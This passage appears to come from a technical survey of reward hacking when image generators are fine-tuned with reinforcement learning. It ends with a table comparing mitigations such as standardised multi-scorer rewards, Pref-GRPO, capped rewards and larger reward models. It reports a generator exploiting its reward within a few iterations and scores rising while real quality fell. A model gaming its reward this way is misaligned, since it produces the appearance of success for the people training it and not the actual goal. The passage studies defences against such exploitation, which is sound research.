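$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The weights $w_k$ therefore determine each scorer's influence, which would not be true in a plain average of HPS and a detector. The weights differ between categories such as portraits and typography to keep the generator from settling into a single style. The formula still magnifies trivial gaps between scores, which the team partly avoids by discarding prompts for which the untrained generator's pictures all score about the same.

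Their reward models learn from ratings of single pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. When they fitted one to pairwise choices instead, the generator trained on it made pictures with more artifacts. They suggest this is because a choice shows only which of two pictures is better, not how good either one is. In Pref-GRPO, the judge compares pictures during the generator's training, so this result doesn't directly contradict it. The evidence is also limited to a set of sample pictures, and the two sets of annotators followed different instructions.

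The team reports that the generator hacked the reward within a few iterations when they trained all 40 denoising steps. They now train only some of the steps, mostly the early, noisy ones. This fits the idea that the reward is easiest to exploit in the late steps, which control fine texture.

In another run, the scores rose steadily while the generator lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' likenesses, because the run didn't use guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each prediction. Training collapsed completely when the team used guidance both to make pictures and to compute the updates, so they use it only to make pictures. Black and colleagues had found the opposite on Stable Diffusion, where training collapsed unless the updates also used guidance, so the right choice seems to depend on the generator or the training method.

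A final stage merged this generator with one trained for editing. The merged model scored 1193 in blind public votes, up from 1115 for the original. That 78-point gain corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons with the original, close to the 60% for Ban and colleagues' final FLUX.2-dev. The report gives no margin of error. It shows that the whole recipe works but not which parts are necessary, because it doesn't test each safeguard separately with human votes.

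| Remedy | What it guards against | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of several scorers | Exploits that fool only one of them, and only slightly | Small human votes and VLM judges, with mostly poor results | One more scorer to run for each reward, and weights to tune |
| Win rates from a VLM (Pref-GRPO) | Outlying scores, and perhaps trivial gaps | Automatic benchmarks and sample pictures | Scoring takes 7 seconds per update instead of 3, with eight pictures per prompt |
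| Flattened score (RSA-FT) | Fine noise and other fragile patterns | Held-out scorers and 17 raters | Extra gradient computations in every update |
| Separate targets for each prompt (Pareto method) | Pushing a prompt past its best honest score | Ten raters, probably 93 votes per comparison | Two hours of preparation and 3% more time per update |
| Capped reward | Exaggerating a requested attribute | Automatic measures, mainly on video | Almost no computing, but real examples to set the cap |
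| Scorer fitted to suit the generator | Errors on the generator's kind of picture | Automatic measures for four attributes | Thousands of labelled real images and generated pairs per attribute |
| Larger reward model (RewardDance) | Poor judgement of familiar pictures | Spread of scores during training, with contrary results from a 27-billion-parameter model | Up to 26 billion parameters to run for each score |
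| Standardised rewards and selected steps (Qwen-Image-2.0-RL) | Dominance by one scorer or style, and rapid hacking in late steps | Public votes on the whole recipe | Human ratings for several VLM scorers, and weights for each category |
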